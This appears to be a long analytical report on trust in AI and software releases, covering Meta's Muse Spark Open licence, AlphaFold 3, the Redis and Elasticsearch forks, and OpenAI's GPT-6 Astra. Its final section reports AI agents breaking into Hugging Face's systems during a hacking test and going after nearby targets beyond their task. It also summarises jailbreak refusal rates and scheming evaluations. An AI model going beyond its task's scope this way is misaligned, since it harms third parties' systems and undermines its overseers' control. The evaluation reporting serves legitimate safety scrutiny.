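Others looked for a commercial motive. Chinese companies led in open-weight models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented open source as essential to challenging them. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggested that Meta had noticed rising AI bills and businesses' desire to control their models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the announcement as another attempt to rescue a struggling strategy. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as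 Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) gave an example of demand for open models. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

These motives are compatible with Zuckerberg's stated principles and resemble his motives in 2024, when he wanted to weaken competitors who sold closed models.

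### Muse Spark Open and its conditions

In August, Ars Technica reported that Meta would open its stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within a few weeks, but Meta took more than nine. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report, so outsiders initially had to take these claims on trust.

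In *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, Riley (2026) summarises Meta's own test results, which put the model well ahead of other American open models and level with some Chinese ones.

| Test | Muse Spark Open | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| JobBench (office-style tasks for AI agents) | 61.8 | Inkling (US) 31.1; Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) 27.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming) | 76.4 | Kimi K3 (China) 85 |
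| MCP-Atlas (choosing and using software tools) | 89.2 | All the others Meta listed scored lower |

The licence is a new one, and stricter than Glimmer's. Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software without paying. Riley lists the main conditions:

- a company that sells the model as an online service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months;
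- products built on the model must display the label "Built with Muse Spark Open";
- nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

The revenue rule matters because most users will reach the model through hosting companies, and the rule gives Meta a claim on that business. Meta demonstrated the model on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, a setup few people own.

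In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) describes the threshold differently, as $20 million a month across a company's whole business. Moonshot's licence for an earlier Kimi model used a monthly figure of that size, which may be the source of the confusion. A hosting company would want a lawyer to settle the point. Lambert also complains more broadly that such licences are complex and untested in court.

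He also points out that the conditions cover the model's output and anything derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on its answers. These terms are hard to reconcile with the essay Zuckerberg had published two months earlier, in which he called for American companies to be free to learn from anything they could observe.

A few days before the release, Meta had announced Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranked behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta kept it closed, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. These reasons are hard to separate because a more capable model is both more useful to attackers and more valuable to sell.

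Muse Spark Open was not Meta's best model when it was released, although Meta wrote in the announcement that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". It was a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta had already launched 1.3 and Muse Wonder. The terms of the release also protect Meta's income from hosting. Meta therefore gave up less than it appeared to, which makes the release weaker evidence of commitment.

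However, regulatory relief does not explain why Meta opened the model, because the company had little relief to gain by opening a model of this size. The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

### Who uses Meta's models now

Meta announced in March 2025 that, by its own count, people had downloaded Llama models a billion times. Chinese models were already catching up. In the year to August 2025 they accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads, against 15.8% for American models, according to Longpre and colleagues. By the summer of 2026 Chinese models also dominated the traffic on OpenRouter.

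Lambert estimated that, without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's closed period lasted only four months, but it followed a year without a new open model, and in this field that was long enough to lose the lead.

Lambert was nonetheless optimistic, because he has repeatedly found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. If that holds, customers care who made a model, perhaps because their lawyers or security staff do. Meta could benefit from this preference even among people who think poorly of it, as many Americans do, mostly because of Facebook. Lambert thought that if anything held the model back, it would be the licence. But he expected many users to ignore it, as almost everyone had ignored Llama's "Built with" rule, and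 he conceded that licences had not so far determined which models people adopt.

Some observers wondered whether safety training had damaged the released model, because it came out after Muse Spark 1.3 but scored lower. Lambert thought it was version 1.2, which had lost about one point on a standard index when it was made safer. People who trusted Meta would probably have assumed this from the start.

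### Whether others can build on the next promise

Meta has kept specific promises better than general ones. In August, Zuckerberg named Muse Spark 1.2 as a model whose weights Meta would release, and they came out in October, late and with more conditions than people might have expected from Glimmer's licence. His 2024 essay presented open source as the way forward for the whole industry but did not commit Meta to opening any particular future model, and the company's next flagship language model after Llama was closed.

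Meta could promise to publish each Muse Spark model a fixed number of months after launch, under the same standard licence, which is the kind of firm commitment that OpenAI's founders avoided. A third reversal would then be obvious at once. The promise would also cost Meta money, since customers might wait for the free version.

How much developers need Meta to keep releasing open models depends on what they are building. The hobbyists in Lee and colleagues' study moved easily between suppliers, because the tools they had written to run Llama, such as llama.cpp, also run models from other companies. They can use whatever Meta offers, leave when it stops, and keep the weights they already have. A business that spends a year adapting one family of models to its own records is in a weaker position, because its model will age and it will want a successor on the same terms. A university group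 that studies how a family of models changes between generations is in a weaker position too.

Both need to know what Meta will publish next year. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, three weeks after Zuckerberg's essay, Constantin reported that the company would not say whether it would release the weights.

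## AlphaFold 3: a closed scientific release reversed after protest

Google DeepMind made a firmer commitment than Meta. Its AlphaFold 3 model predicts the shapes of biological molecules and how they fit together. Under pressure from biologists in May 2024, the company said what it would release, to whom and by when, and then released it as promised.

### How AlphaFold 2 became a standard tool

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids in minutes or hours. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 dominated CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet made public. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold has since made more than 200 million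 predictions, and that two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in 2021, but not its training code. Almost immediately, users found that simple changes to the input let the program predict how two proteins fit together. DeepMind's own researchers acknowledge this in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). Others provided services that DeepMind did not offer directly, building websites for people who could not program, running the model on huge batches of proteins, or adapting it to one type of protein.

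### Publication without the program

On 8 May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, described AlphaFold 3 in the journal Nature. The model could predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so predicting how they bind to proteins mattered most commercially. On a test set of 428 protein structures, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule correctly far more often than the standard programs, even though those programs were given the protein's true structure and AlphaFold 3 was not.

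The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer would still have to turn into software. Outsiders could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial purposes and up to ten times a day. They had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so a chemist could not test the paper's central claim about drugs on a new compound. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reported that Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 in its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

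Ten scientists protested in an open letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024). The letter accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company gaining the prestige of publishing in a scientific journal for a result that other scientists could not reproduce. It called the amount of disclosure "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He told GEN that he had warned the editors against publishing without code, and that they never showed him the revised version.

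The list of endorsers of *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024) was final by 28 May and had more than 1,050 names, according to the archive record. The endorsers included Carolyn Bertozzi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and employees of drug companies such as Sanofi and Moderna.

Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). She said the journal's policy favours sharing code but allows exceptions, and that editors weigh matters such as biosecurity. About a week after the letter, an unsigned editorial argued that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a journal, so journals should work with companies to get more of it reviewed and published. Some Retraction Watch readers agreed, and one preferred a restricted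 publication to a secret. Another calculated that a dozen students with accounts could run 7,000 predictions a month. That was true once the daily limit had doubled, but more predictions did not help anyone whose molecule was missing from the list.

The editorial's argument has some force, because scientists did learn a great deal from the paper. But it does not explain why Nature should hold a university to a stricter rule than Google, which was the main objection of several of the letter's supporters. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford, wrote that companies need not share anything, but that a paper nobody can verify is an advertisement.

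Biosecurity was an even weaker defence of the limits on access, and Isomorphic's business is a likelier reason for them. An opinion piece in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly cited biosecurity. Jumper told reporters that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added risk.

### The promise and the release

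DeepMind gave way in less than a week. After the letter passed 500 signatures, Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic announced on X that they would release the model, "incl weights", for academic use within six months. On 14 May, the forum user boboviz (2024) noted the promise in *AlphaFold 3*, along with an increase in the website's limit to 20 predictions a day.

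The companies released the code and weights on 11 November, just inside the deadline, according to a note added to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Nature then linked the code to the original paper through *Addendum*, a short notice by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024). These steps addressed most of the letter's complaints.

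| Complaint in the letter | What academics had after 11 November 2024 |
|---|---|
| The reviewer could not examine the code | Code that anyone could examine, six months after publication |
| The website allowed only ten predictions a day | No daily limit on their own computers |
| Nobody could test new drug-like molecules | A version that accepts them |
| Turning the pseudocode into software would take months | Working software |

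The AlphaFold 3 code carried a Creative Commons licence that forbade commercial use. Google DeepMind's request form for the weights, *AlphaFold 3*, required researchers to apply from a non-commercial organisation and let Google refuse at its "sole discretion". Recipients may not pass the weights to other organisations, do research on behalf of a company, or use the model's predictions to train a similar model. Each copy of the weights contains a unique identifier, which would presumably let Google trace a leak. The form's list of key conditions covers commerce and competition but not biosecurity.

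DeepMind did more to repair trust than OpenAI, which released a weaker model than those it had withheld. Biologists had complained that they could not run AlphaFold 3, and DeepMind gave them that model while it was still the best of its kind, although the signatories who worked for drug companies got nothing. DeepMind had promised access to a specific group by a specific date, so anyone could check whether it had kept its promise.

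DeepMind also had less trust to rebuild, because it had not promised to publish AlphaFold 3. Biologists expected the code because AlphaFold 2's had been released and Nature's written policy called for it. If anyone broke a promise, it was Nature, which did little to make amends. In its editorial, the journal said its editors would continue to judge each reason for withholding code and could decline a paper.

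The release is good evidence that DeepMind keeps a specific public promise. It is weaker evidence that the company values openness, because academics were not paying for AlphaFold 3 and the terms excluded the companies that might have paid. A firm that cared only about its standing among scientists could have made the same release at little cost. Nobody appears to have surveyed structural biologists about their trust in DeepMind before or after the release, so their later actions have to serve as evidence.

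### The replacements

Other groups had started to rebuild AlphaFold 3 without waiting for DeepMind. They had more to work from than the volunteers who tried to copy GPT-3, because DeepMind had trained its model on public scientific databases and described the method in detail. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before DeepMind released its own weights. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November.

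| Model | Maker | Licence for the weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Google's own terms | No |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology and partners | MIT licence | Yes |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| OpenFold3-preview | A laboratory at Columbia University and the OpenFold consortium | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

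Tests by outsiders mostly favoured the original at first. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR* compared AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on complexes that matter to the immune system, with each model generating 100 structures per complex. AlphaFold 3 generally beat the other two, but on one of the three kinds of complex it did no better than TCRmodel2, a specialised tool that academics had built on AlphaFold's earlier open code. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 docked antibodies successfully 47.9% of the time on another benchmark, well ahead of the others.

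Open-source models later narrowed the gap with AlphaFold 3, but reviewers disagree about whether they have closed it. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places Boltz-2, released in 2025, slightly below AlphaFold 3. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that Boltz-2 does notably better on recently published structures, particularly on antibodies. The two papers may have relied on different test proteins, so a biologist choosing a model would benefit from trying both models on a familiar case.

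Because researchers could run AlphaFold 3, they also found a fault that accuracy scores alone would not have shown. Masters and colleagues altered a protein's binding site and found that the model still tended to place the small molecule there. Apparently it was partly recalling structures from its training data and had not fully learned why molecules bind.

Researchers returned to AlphaFold 3 but kept using the substitutes. *ABCFold* (Elliott, Simpkin and Rigden, 2025) describes a tool that runs AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on the same input, because it was not yet clear that they performed equally well on every kind of target. The tool can install Boltz-1 and Chai-1 automatically, but every user has to request AlphaFold 3's weights from Google. In July 2026 boboviz described work that steers AlphaFold 3 with laboratory measurements while it is generating a structure, which the website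 had never allowed. There is no reliable count of how many scientists use each kind of model.

Some researchers need a model they can retrain, which only the substitutes for AlphaFold 3 offer. Mohammed AlQuaraishi, the Columbia biologist whose laboratory leads OpenFold, wanted people to be able to retrain it on their own data, including private data. His group had earlier built a retrainable version of AlphaFold 2 and found that, even when trained only on proteins made of helices, it predicted the rough geometry of the flat sheets found in many other proteins. DeepMind has released only the code for running AlphaFold 3, and its terms exclude the drug companies that own much of the private data. OpenFold aims to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly and allows commercial use. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* noted that DeepMind had opened its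 code only after the petition.

DeepMind moved the AlphaFold 3 code to the Apache 2.0 licence in June 2026, as boboviz noted at the time and Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* project page confirms. The weights stayed under the old restrictions, so a company may now build on the code but has to train or find other weights. Several free models already offered companies both code and weights by then, so DeepMind probably gave up very little. The website still allows only non-commercial use, and it accepts a narrower range of small molecules than the downloadable version.

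### Tighter publishing rules and a closed successor

While DeepMind was repairing its relations with biologists, it was making it harder for its own researchers to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing anything like the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish. The policy targeted work that might help competitors, which AlphaFold mostly was not. The AlphaFold 3 licence is similar in that it lets academics use the model but not rivals.

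In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, Kohli said DeepMind had built projects around single scientific problems for nine years and now wanted systems based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that could help with many kinds of research. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper had left the company, and Jumper was moving to Anthropic.

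Randolph found that scientists took this calmly, partly because people outside DeepMind had already reproduced and extended much of the work. DeepMind has kept the database and website running. Within days of the news, it also released an update that lets AlphaFold 3 run, slowly, on computers without a graphics processor. OpenAI had treated its neglected research toolkit, Gym, much worse.

AlphaFold 3's strongest successor, the Drug Design Engine that Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026, is closed. It more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins bind small molecules. The company calls the system proprietary and uses it for its own drugs and its partners'. In November it raised $5 billion, partly to develop the engine further (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Chai Discovery has also restricted its newer antibody-design system, Chai-2, to its own use and its partners'.

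Isomorphic announced the engine on its own website, where the 2024 letter had said such announcements belonged. The protesters could press DeepMind because it wanted to publish in Nature, which had a written policy they could quote. They have no comparable leverage over a company that publishes its results in a press release.

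## Elastic and Redis: software companies that closed their code and reopened it

Biologists who could not run AlphaFold 3 had to wait for DeepMind or train a replacement. Users of open-source software have a quicker remedy when an owner closes its code, because they can legally fork the last open version. Programmers forked the code of Elastic and Redis, and both companies later returned to open-source licences. The closings and reopenings have exact dates, and each project's public history lists who wrote every change. Outsiders can therefore count the contributors who left, but have no similar way to count people who stopped admiring OpenAI.

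Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of text and records. Redis makes a program of the same name that keeps data in a computer's memory so that applications can fetch it quickly. Both companies sell extra features and hosted versions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sold hosted versions, and the original licences let it do so without paying either company.

### The licences

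Elasticsearch and Redis started under permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with the code, including sell it. Their later licences differ mainly in what they require of companies that offer the software as an online service.

| Licence | Where it applies | What a company selling the software as a service must do | Open source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Elasticsearch until 2021; OpenSearch | Keep the legal notices | Yes |
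| BSD | Redis until 2024; Valkey | Keep the legal notices | Yes |
| Elastic License | Elasticsearch since 2021 | Not allowed | No |
| RSAL | Redis since 2024 | Not allowed | No |
| SSPL | Elasticsearch since 2021; Redis since 2024 | Publish the code of all the software that runs the service | No |
| AGPL | Elasticsearch since 2024; Redis since 2025 | Publish its changes to the program itself | Yes |

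The SSPL, which the database company MongoDB introduced in 2018, resembles a stronger version of the AGPL. It covers the supporting software as well as the program (FOSS Force, 2024). AWS would have had to publish much of its own system to comply, so for a cloud company the license is close to a ban. The Open Source Initiative never approved it.

### Elastic closes, and Amazon copies

Elastic moved Elasticsearch from Apache 2.0 to the SSPL and the Elastic License on 3 February 2021, complaining that Amazon profited from the program without contributing enough. It titled its announcement "Doubling Down on Open", which *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) describes as open-washing. On 12 April Amazon released OpenSearch, a fork of the last Apache version.

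Dawn Foster, a researcher at CHAOSS, a project that studies the health of open-source software, compared three programs with their forks: Elasticsearch with OpenSearch, Redis with Valkey, and the infrastructure tool Terraform with OpenTofu. She downloaded each project's commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and identified the contributors' employers from their profiles and email addresses, then from LinkedIn and conversations with people in the projects. Because this was slow, she did it by hand only for regular contributors, those with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch and at least five for the other projects.

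| Program and period | Regular contributors from the company | Regular contributors from outside | Outsiders' share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before closing | 67 | 3 | 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after closing | 65 | 2 | 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year before reopening | 99 | 1 | under 1% |
| Redis, year before closing | 6 | 12 | 54% |
| Redis, six months after closing | 7 | 0 | 0% |

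Elastic lost almost no outside contributors after closing its code because it had few to begin with. Most people outside the company used Elasticsearch without contributing code, so commit counts don't measure how many users left.

OpenSearch began as an Amazon project. In its first year, regular contributors employed by Amazon wrote 80% of the added lines. Their share was 63% in the year to September 2024. Six outsiders also contributed regularly that year, but one of them, at the cloud company Aiven, wrote most of the outsiders' code. Amazon then gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, less than three weeks after Elastic announced its return to open source.

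### Redis loses its outside programmers

In 2018, Redis promised in a blog post that it would always keep its BSD licence. It broke that promise on 20 March 2024, when it switched to the RSAL and the SSPL, again blaming the cloud companies. The promise was more specific than any OpenAI made about its models.

Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, evidently foresaw a fork. According to FOSS Force, he told TechCrunch that he "wouldn't be surprised if Amazon sponsors a fork." Eight days after the licence change, the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4 under the old BSD licence, run by former Redis maintainers.

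Before the change, outsiders had made about twice as many commits to Redis as the company's own staff. Redis employees had added more lines, but a few very large changes inflated that figure. In the six months after the change, no outsider made more than a handful of commits. Most of the regular outside contributors went to Valkey, where Foster counted 29 regular contributors from ten companies in the first six months. Eighteen of them had previously worked on Redis, and Amazon employed 13.

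Valkey kept growing. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, counted 52 regular contributors from 13 companies over its first full year. The Linux Foundation's *Forking Ahead* counted 150 contributors, presumably because it included people who contributed only once or twice. Foster's count is the better guide to whether a project can survive, since it needs regular contributors to review the occasional contributions.

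### Why the companies came back

Elastic announced on 29 August 2024 that it would add the AGPL as an option beside its existing licences. Its founder, Shay Banon, denied that closing the code had been a mistake. He wrote in the announcement that the change had been painful but "it worked", because Amazon now had its own product under its own name, customers were less confused, and Elastic felt safe enough to return to an open-source licence. He also wrote that the company had never stopped believing in open source.

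Redis added the AGPL on 1 May 2025, starting with version 8. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) said that closing the code had "achieved our goal", because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community". He did not mention Redis's 2018 promise to keep the BSD licence, which the AGPL does not fulfil.

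Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and blogs as antirez, had rejoined the company late in 2024. He argued for the AGPL because in practice programmers had never accepted the SSPL as an open licence. After the switch he wrote that the AGPL's main advantage was that people "understood" it. Company lawyers have been familiar with the AGPL since 2007, though some firms still forbid it.

Elastic and Redis gave up little by reopening their code, so the move was weak evidence of commitment to open source. The AGPL allows Amazon to sell Elasticsearch or Redis again if it publishes its changes, so the two companies gave up some legal protection. But by then Amazon had invested in its own versions and had little reason to go back. The protection may also not have been worth much. Foster cites an analysis by Rachel Stephens, of the analyst firm RedMonk, that found no evidence that closing the code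 had improved such companies' financial results.

### Whether people returned

Foster's 2024 counts for Elasticsearch and Redis end before either company reopened its code, so they can measure the damage from closing it but not any recovery. Decisions by the people who distribute software are better evidence of recovery. Most servers run a version of Linux maintained by volunteers or staff who choose which programs to include, and many of them will not include software without an open-source licence.

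Several Linux distributions had replaced Redis by the time it returned to an open-source licence. Fedora dropped it starting with version 41, and Red Hat's commercial system did so starting with version 10. Arch Linux gave two weeks' notice of its switch to Valkey in April 2025 (Arch Linux's *Valkey to replace Redis in the [extra] Repository*), so its deadline fell around when Redis became open source again. Remi (2025), a volunteer who packages software for Fedora and Red Hat users, wrote in *Valkey version 9.0* that many people had already switched to Valkey and wanted to stay with it. He said he might propose Redis for Fedora again if he found "enough motivation and energy".

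Other distributions did take Redis back or keep it. Debian's current stable version includes both Redis 8.0 and Valkey, according to Debian's *redis* page. Debian could hardly have included Redis 8.0 under the SSPL. Alpine Linux 3.22 also has both programs, but its *Package details* list Redis in the "community" collection and Valkey in "main", which Alpine supports for longer. The AGPL therefore restored Redis's access to some distributions, but they now offer Valkey as well, where Redis had once been the only option.

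Valkey's *Community* page lists AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent as participants, while Microsoft launched a managed Redis service in partnership with Redis the month the company reopened its code.

Some customers were still leaving Redis a year and a half after it became open source again in May 2025. In November 2026 Cloud.gov, the US government's cloud platform, stopped offering Redis for new projects and gave existing users until 15 January 2027 to move to Valkey. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reported that Cloud.gov cited the 2024 licence change. Cloud.gov buys this service from Amazon, which has its own reasons to prefer Valkey, so the decision may reflect Amazon's preference as much as a loss of trust in Redis.

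Reactions at the time were mixed. Simon Willison wrote in *Redis is open source again* (2025) that he was "absolutely thrilled". Amanda Brock, head of the British open-technology body OpenUK, had called Elastic's return "great news" in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*. Eight months later, in The Stack's *Redis reverts to open source*, she was "becoming weary" of companies that returned to open source, and wondered how long Redis would stay. Redis had already backed down once, over an earlier restriction called the Commons Clause. She gave Redis's second return less credit than Elastic's first, which may be relevant to Meta. In *Developers Burned by Elasticsearch's License Change Aren't Going Back*, Gooding (2024) found many developers who saw Elastic's return as a strategic move. Nobody polled a representative group of either program's users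 about trust.

### Why reopening the licence was not enough

When Redis closed its code, the dispute was entirely about the licence. A company that couldn't accept the new terms had to leave, but would have stayed if Redis had reversed the decision the next week.

A year later, the new licence removed the same company's original reason to leave Redis but didn't give it a reason to return. Valkey worked, had its own releases and maintainers, and was being sold by cloud companies. Moving in 2024 had been easy because the two programs were nearly identical, but each has since added features that the other lacks, so moving back would take work. The company would also have to rely on Redis's promises again.

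Redict, a smaller fork, is the clearest example. Its founder, Drew DeVault, wanted a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms. Redis's AGPL licence is copyleft, unlike Valkey's BSD licence, so on licences alone he should have preferred Redis. But when he shut Redict down in November 2026, he sent his users to Valkey. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reported that he did so because people who contribute code to Redis sign an agreement that could let the company change the licence again. DeVault is a committed opponent of such agreements and hardly a typical user, but he chose Valkey because of who controlled it, despite preferring copyleft.

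None of OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors in its first year had worked on Terraform before, so a fork doesn't need the original programmers if enough companies depend on the software and will pay people to learn it.

### What a neutral foundation protects

Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine steering committee members from eight companies: two from AWS and one each from Alibaba, Apple, Ericsson, Google Cloud, Oracle, Percona and Tencent. None of these companies can change the project's licence alone. The BSD licence lets any of them build a private product from the code, but the shared version would carry on.

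This arrangement is slower than having one owner, as Jacob Murphy of Google conceded at Valkey's conference in October 2026. But he argued that the project can survive a change of strategy at any one member, Pham (2026) reported in *ValkeyConf 2026*. She also reported that the number of contributors had nearly doubled in 2026 and the amount of proposed code had roughly tripled, partly because of AI coding tools. This makes contributor counts from 2026 hard to compare with Foster's, and Valkey's maintainers now struggle to review all the proposed code.

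Foundation ownership does not guarantee that a project's ready-to-run releases stay free. Foster's 2026 talk describes Linkerd, a networking tool that belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. Its sponsor, Buoyant, put the stable releases behind a paywall but left the code open. Foundation projects also depend on companies that have their own reasons for paying engineers to work on them. AWS, for example, wrote that it had "a large business interest" in Valkey's success.

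Transferring a project to a foundation is still a stronger safeguard than promising to keep it open. When OpenAI transferred AGENTS.md to one, it gave up the power that Redis used in 2024 to make its licence more restrictive.

### Where AI models differ

Valkey's programmers copied the current version of Redis, including its source code, and could improve it the same day. The volunteers who set out to replace GPT-3 had no copy of it to start from.

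Even a published model is harder for outsiders to develop further than open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in Valkey can submit a few changed lines, and if a maintainer reads and accepts them, every user gets the repair in the next release. A developer who retrains gpt-oss on legal documents gets a separate model, and nobody can check the change by reading it because it consists of small shifts in an enormous number of weights. Techniques for merging retrained models are unreliable and do not accumulate improvements as a software project does, so a popular model ends up with many separate variants and no shared successor.

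Producing a real successor to an AI model requires training a new one from scratch. Fifty programmers on company salaries can maintain a database, but training even gpt-oss-120b cost millions of dollars, and frontier models cost far more. AlphaFold 3 was an exception, as university groups managed to rebuild it.

When Meta stopped publishing its main models, developers could switch to other companies' models, though those companies could also stop publishing theirs. Developers could not build Llama 5 themselves. An AI company that closes its models therefore faces competition from other companies but not from a fork of its own work.

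Easy switching also helps a company that reopens its models. The same tools run many makers' models, so a developer can try a newly opened one in an afternoon, without the migration that keeps Valkey's users from returning to Redis. Meta could therefore win back users faster than Redis has, even those who expect it to close its models again.

If OpenAI gave gpt-oss to a neutral foundation, the foundation could protect the model's name and licence, but it would also need money and processors to train a replacement as the model became outdated. The thousand volunteers behind BLOOM could train their model only because they were given time on a publicly funded French supercomputer.

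## GPT-6 Astra: who can check a closed frontier model

Programmers could replace Redis because they already had a copy of its code, but nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of GPT-6 Astra, the closed model that the company released in September 2026. OpenAI considers Astra capable of serious cyberattacks, so it is important that its account of the model is right. Anyone who wants to check that account has to ask OpenAI for access.

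### The Critical finding

OpenAI judges its models by its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Before Astra, no OpenAI model had reached the framework's "Critical" level, which is above the "High" level OpenAI had discussed when it released gpt-oss. On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, it confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

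Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, with no human help;
- invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from beginning to end, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence came mostly from its own tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other tests, led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected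 browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards lowered the risk enough to release Astra. When testers used tricks called jailbreaks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would stay within their task, because it had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. It gave both models the hardest problems from that test, left tempting targets nearby, and set the safeguards to observe without intervening. Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

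After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back some larger runs for longer. It released Astra on 3 September and at first planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

### Who could test OpenAI's claims

OpenAI claimed that Astra is dangerous and that its safeguards make it safe enough to release. Outsiders have been better able to check the danger than the safeguards. The security firm Irregular tested Sol and Astra on breaking into software and hardware that anyone can buy, with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. OpenAI was also reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers, who can check whether they are real.

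These results don't settle whether Astra is Critical, because that depends on how many systems count as "many", which OpenAI decides. OpenAI had a reason not to exaggerate the danger, since the rating brought delays and extra work. But calling a model dangerous also gets it noticed, as happened with GPT-2.

The safeguards are much harder to check, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in people believing they work. Customers can try to trick Astra into helping with an attack, but they can't test a version without safeguards or see how often the company's monitors miss something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists outside evaluations of the model's behaviour by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo had three days with Astra and, according to its *Scheming research*, did not regard its results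 as substantial evidence either way.

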